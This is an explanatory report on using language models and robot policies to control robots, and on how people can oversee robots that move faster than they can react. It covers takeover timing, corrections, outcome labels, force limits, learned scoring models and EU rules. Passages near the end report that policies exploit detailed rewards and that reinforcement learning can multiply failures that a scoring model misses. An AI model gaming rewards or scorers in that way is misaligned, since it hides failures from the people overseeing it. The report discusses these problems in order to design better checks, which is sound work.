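General language models may be able to control a robot without demonstrations of the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised a task for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

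The models prepared for each task through their own practice, not from teleoperated recordings, so they had no operator's pauses or detours to copy. But a language model usually depends on other software to move the joints. In tests run before GPT-6 Astra's release, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The data used to train such a controller would still affect how the robot moves.

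Newer models can do more on real robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph after five attempts. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a two-armed robot, had a 90% success rate on a test of choosing the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. The robot's control had to allow for the model's slow responses, and each episode cost about $5.

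Dedicated robot policies remain better than language models at intricate movement. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 describes a simulated benchmark called RoboColiseum in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four leading language models did better on it than dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a dedicated policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one set of tests, the full language-model system averaged 16.7 planning decisions and 32.5 minutes, far too slow to compete with a teleoperator.

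## Human oversight of robots that outperform their operators

A person overseeing a robot can stop it or take over the controls, correct it by demonstrating something better, or judge how well it did. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a system for improving a policy learned by imitation through further practice, one operator does all of this. The operator steers the robot through unfamiliar situations, forces a reset if it gets into a dangerous state, and labels each attempt a success or a failure. Delay, narrow inputs and embodiment mismatch interfere with taking over or correcting the robot, because the operator has to control it through a device, while judging an attempt only requires seeing what happened.

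### Taking over in time

Physical Intelligence measured its Ethernet insertions in control steps. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, the paper on RL tokens, give a rate of 50 steps a second. The median insertions by the practised policy, the teleoperators and the copied policy therefore lasted

$$\frac{66}{50} = 1.32 \text{ s}, \qquad \frac{146}{50} = 2.92 \text{ s}, \qquad \frac{228}{50} = 4.56 \text{ s}$$

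Suppose something goes wrong during an insertion. The picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the stop command has to reach the robot. On a rig with 80 ms of video delay and 70 ms for sending and processing the command, the machine's share is 0.15 seconds. If the insertion lasts $T$ and the operator takes $t_h$ to react, the operator can stop it before it ends only if the fault begins within the first

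$$T - (t_h + 0.15)$$

seconds. This ignores the time the arm needs to brake.

Researchers have measured reaction times like this in drivers who take control of automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such studies, reports mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The table below uses 0.69 and 2.72 seconds, along with 0.2 seconds for someone waiting to press a button. Each cell gives the part of the insertion in which a fault can begin and still leave time to stop the robot.

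| Speed of insertion | Operator takes 0.2 s | Operator takes 0.69 s | Operator takes 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after practice (1.32 s) | First 73% | First 36% | None |
| Teleoperator (2.92 s) | First 88% | First 71% | First 2% |
| Copied policy (4.56 s) | First 92% | First 82% | First 37% |

The insertion lengths and driving times were measured, but the percentages are estimates for an imaginary rig. They may be too optimistic, because drivers in these studies often respond to an alarm, while a robot's supervisor may have to notice the fault without one. They may also be too pessimistic, because many of the drivers were busy with something else.

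Mutzenich (2022) argues in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that remote operators inevitably know less about a vehicle's surroundings than someone inside it. People understood remote driving scenes less well when Mutzenich added a rear-view picture, but they responded faster and more accurately when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen.

An operator who takes over in time still has to control the robot well. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024), in *Act-and-Wait Strategy for Mitigating the Effect of Latency in Remote Driving*, simulated a car following a straight line. Steering that worked with a half-second delay became unstable with a one-second delay. Software made it stable again by switching the steering on and off periodically, much as Ferrell's operators moved and waited. No person drove the simulated car, but an operator who continuously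 corrects a fast robot through a long delay could cause similar instability.

Narrow inputs are a bigger problem for taking over a robot than for stopping it, which takes only a button. If a humanoid is bending, reaching and stepping at once, an operator with narrow inputs can't command all of those movements together. Embodiment mismatch can also cause trouble at handover. *ROVE* (2026) cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand jump abruptly and worsened what followed. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had the leader arms mirror a two-armed robot's movements while the policy was in control, so that the supervisor could take hold of the leaders and continue from the same pose.

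Supervisors have more time to intervene over a whole task than during a single quick step. Xu and colleagues' tasks took 30 to 120 seconds, so a person could pause the robot before it brought the plug to the socket, even if the insertion was too quick to interrupt. During training, an operator chose when the practised policy took over from the VLA. A final round of training can teach the VLA when to hand over, which saves labour but removes a natural point for a person to check.

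*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that if people decide when to intervene, they must watch the robot constantly and predict what it will do next. A robot can instead ask for help when its policy is uncertain. That could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but the robot won't ask for help if its policy is confident and wrong.

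### Why corrections lose value

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how good people's corrections are. Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised robots learning three simulated tasks. They could take over with a SpaceMouse, which moved the gripper along three axes and opened or closed it.

For each task, the team also trained a reference policy to near-optimal performance and used it to score people's actions:

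$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. The best possible score is 1. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. If the reference policy's action left 20 steps to the goal, an action with a score of 3.16 would leave about 63.

In 30.1% of the corrections, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took over. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

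The comparison with demonstrations is slightly biased against the corrections, because people tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress and so often began from an awkward position. The comparison with the robot's own actions avoids this problem by using the same situation for both. But these robots were still learning, and people often outperformed them. Once a robot has practised until it outperforms its operators at a motion, their corrections to that motion will probably help less often.

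Robots also learn less from late corrections. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off a road. If the supervisor intervenes just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. In their simulated tasks, policies learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones. Human supervisors sometimes waited to see whether the policy would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. A faster robot would leave supervisors even less time to intervene.

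Xu and colleagues retrained the VLA to copy the corrections people had made during their Ethernet insertion experiment. It succeeded about as often as the policy that had practised, but it gained much less speed because the people's corrections were slow.

The practised policy also learned a movement that no operator had shown it. If the plug didn't go in at once, the robot pressed and wiggled it slightly until it did, whereas the copied policy typically backed away and tried again. A supervisor who had only seen the operators' method might mistake the wiggle for a fault and interrupt the robot.

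Corrections remain useful where the person knows something the robot doesn't, such as which socket to use or how to free a snagged cable. They can also serve as hints instead of examples to copy. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a small bonus $b$ for each step in which a person intervened. A model called the optimistic critic learns to predict

$$r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

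where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The other model, $Q_{\text{task}}$, estimates future reward without any bonuses. If its estimates included them, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that had led people to intervene. As people intervene less, the bonuses affect less of the training data and the ordinary reward takes over.

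The team used this method to improve a VLA on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The improved VLA put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10 for the other method. People also controlled the robot for less of the training time, 18% compared with 25% on the backpack task and 11% compared with 24% on the pouring task. The exact gains are uncertain because some of these results are based on only one or two dozen interventions.

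### Judging the outcome

People can guide a robot towards a movement they cannot perform themselves by judging its results. A person can check whether a cable is plugged in no matter how fast the robot did it, and because the cable stays where it is, half a second of delay makes no difference to this yes-or-no judgement. In work by Xu and colleagues, a supervisor labelled every attempt a success or a failure, over 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, and the robot learned from those labels to insert a plug faster than its operators could.

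Supervisors might judge a robot's attempts better by comparing them. Zhu, Meger and Dudek cite research that people are generally better at relative judgements than absolute ones. A supervisor could watch two recorded insertions in slow motion and choose the gentler one, without deciding how gentle an insertion needs to be.

The final state doesn't show everything the robot did to reach it. A robot may plug in a cable after swinging its elbow through the space where a colleague usually stands. A supervisor who sees only the plug would miss this, but might notice it in a recording of the whole task.

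Video can also fail to show force. In the Maniformer team's trials, stiff and compliant robots could both open the door, but the stiff one used much more force. Someone labeling the attempts from video could reward the robot for straining the hinge, unless the recording also includes the forces.

How success is defined also matters. Teegavarapu and colleagues counted the coffee task as complete if at least half of the beans landed in the beaker. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a robot trained on this criterion would not be penalized for spilling the other half. More detailed rewards don't necessarily solve the problem, since Humanoid found that policies often exploit them in unexpected ways. A success label can also miss the intention behind a task, as when a copilot successfully picks up the wrong cup.

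### Setting goals and leaving the movement to the machine

Engineers have long looked for ways to supervise a machine without steering it. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed supervisory control for manipulators on the Moon and beyond. A person on Earth would set the goals, and a computer beside the manipulator would make limited decisions about how to reach them.

McCandlish (1967) tested supervisory control at MIT in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. Two people used a pair of simulated fingers to put a block in a hole, with a delay of 12.8 seconds. They could call up automatic routines to pick up the block, search for the hole, and lower and release the block. With all three routines, the average number of commands fell from 30.3 to 20.5 for one person and from 24.2 to 16.4 for the other.

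The routines didn't reliably save time. One person took 207 seconds with them and 210 without, and the other took 286 with them and 230 without. When there was no delay, both took roughly 50% longer with the routines, which irritated them. But they found the long delay much easier to cope with when they used the routines. They also wanted an occasional picture while a routine ran, for reassurance that it was working. McCandlish saw some signs that the routines made people careless, but the number of errors did not differ significantly.

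In a later study, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four manual methods on six tasks, including digging and opening a valve. To remove a nut, the operator placed the robot's hand on it and gave a signal. The computer then turned the nut half a revolution at a time, pulling after each turn to check whether it was free, until it came off. Even without added delay, supervisory control outperformed three of the manual methods. With the fourth, which used paired arms that transmitted force, operators were slightly faster but made more errors.

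For a fast Ethernet insertion, a supervisor could choose the socket, approve the attempt and inspect the result without having to react within 1.32 seconds. But nobody would oversee the movement while it happens, so the robot would need its own way to detect trouble. The supervisor would also have to state the goal in terms the robot can act on, which is easy for "plug the cable into the left socket" but hard for "tidy up without moving anything I still need."

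### Automatic limits on force and speed

A machine can react to force much sooner than a person can. Suppose an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre keeps moving its target into a rigid surface at 10 cm per second. The force rises by

$$2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 200 \text{ newtons per second}$$

An operator who stops the arm after 0.84 seconds, the total for the fastest drivers in the earlier example, lets the force reach 168 newtons, unless the motors give out first. A controller that checks the force 50 times a second can catch an excess within 20 ms, during which the force rises by only 4 newtons. (Both figures again ignore braking.)

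Humanoid uses this kind of safeguard while its robots practise. Their arms yield to unexpected contact, but only until a joint reaches the end of its travel, so a separate program monitors the force and torque at the wrist. If either passes a limit, the program halts the robot and replays its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm back. This also ends the attempt, so the robot learns to avoid triggering the safeguard. The company reports that this happened less and less often during training.

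The reflex responds only after contact has begun. A wrist sensor also can't be expected to detect a person's hand trapped at the robot's elbow. Many kinds of harm, such as pouring coffee onto a laptop, involve little force.

Limits on speed and position take effect before contact. An arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Teegavarapu and colleagues kept their single-armed robot's commanded movements inside a safety box. But a speed limit removes some of the improvement the robot gained from practice, and any fixed limit can block legitimate movements, such as the fast pull that triggered safety stops in Zhou's paper task.

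### Models that score robot behaviour

People can't label every attempt once many robots are working all day. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models and predictions of progress could replace some of their human labels. Teegavarapu and colleagues already used a learned classifier in one real-robot task. The classifier gave the robot a reward when it detected the pen in the bowl, and the robot learned the task from those rewards.

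A model that flags failed attempts could greatly reduce the number people have to review. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts and fails in 1% of them. If the model had the same error rates as Narayanan and colleagues' system for scoring demonstrations, it would catch about 86 of the 100 failures, miss the other 14, and wrongly flag about 275 of the 9,900 successes. People would review about 361 attempts instead of 10,000.

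This estimate assumes that the robot's failures resemble the ones the model has seen, which becomes less likely if the robot also trains on the model's scores. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a high score, including failures that the model wrongly rates as successes, so failures like the 14 it missed could become more common while the average score rises. People would still need to inspect a random sample of the attempts that the model approved. They could also check those attempts against force readings or other measurements that the model doesn't use, because a model that sees only camera images can miss the same things as a person watching the video.

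### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The human oversight duty itself didn't change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated in October 2026, says that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

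A factory robot will usually come under different rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the 2026 changes to the EU AI Act removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, and Ståhl and Romani worry that workers will lack clear protection until then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only bought time.

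The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines whose behaviour evolves. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and range of movement, and it must be possible to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

Neither Article 14 nor this requirement sets a minimum time for a person to act. A robot with a working stop button could still finish an insertion before anyone pressed the button. For movements that fast, a manufacturer would in practice have to rely on automatic limits during the movement, and on people to approve it beforehand and check the result.
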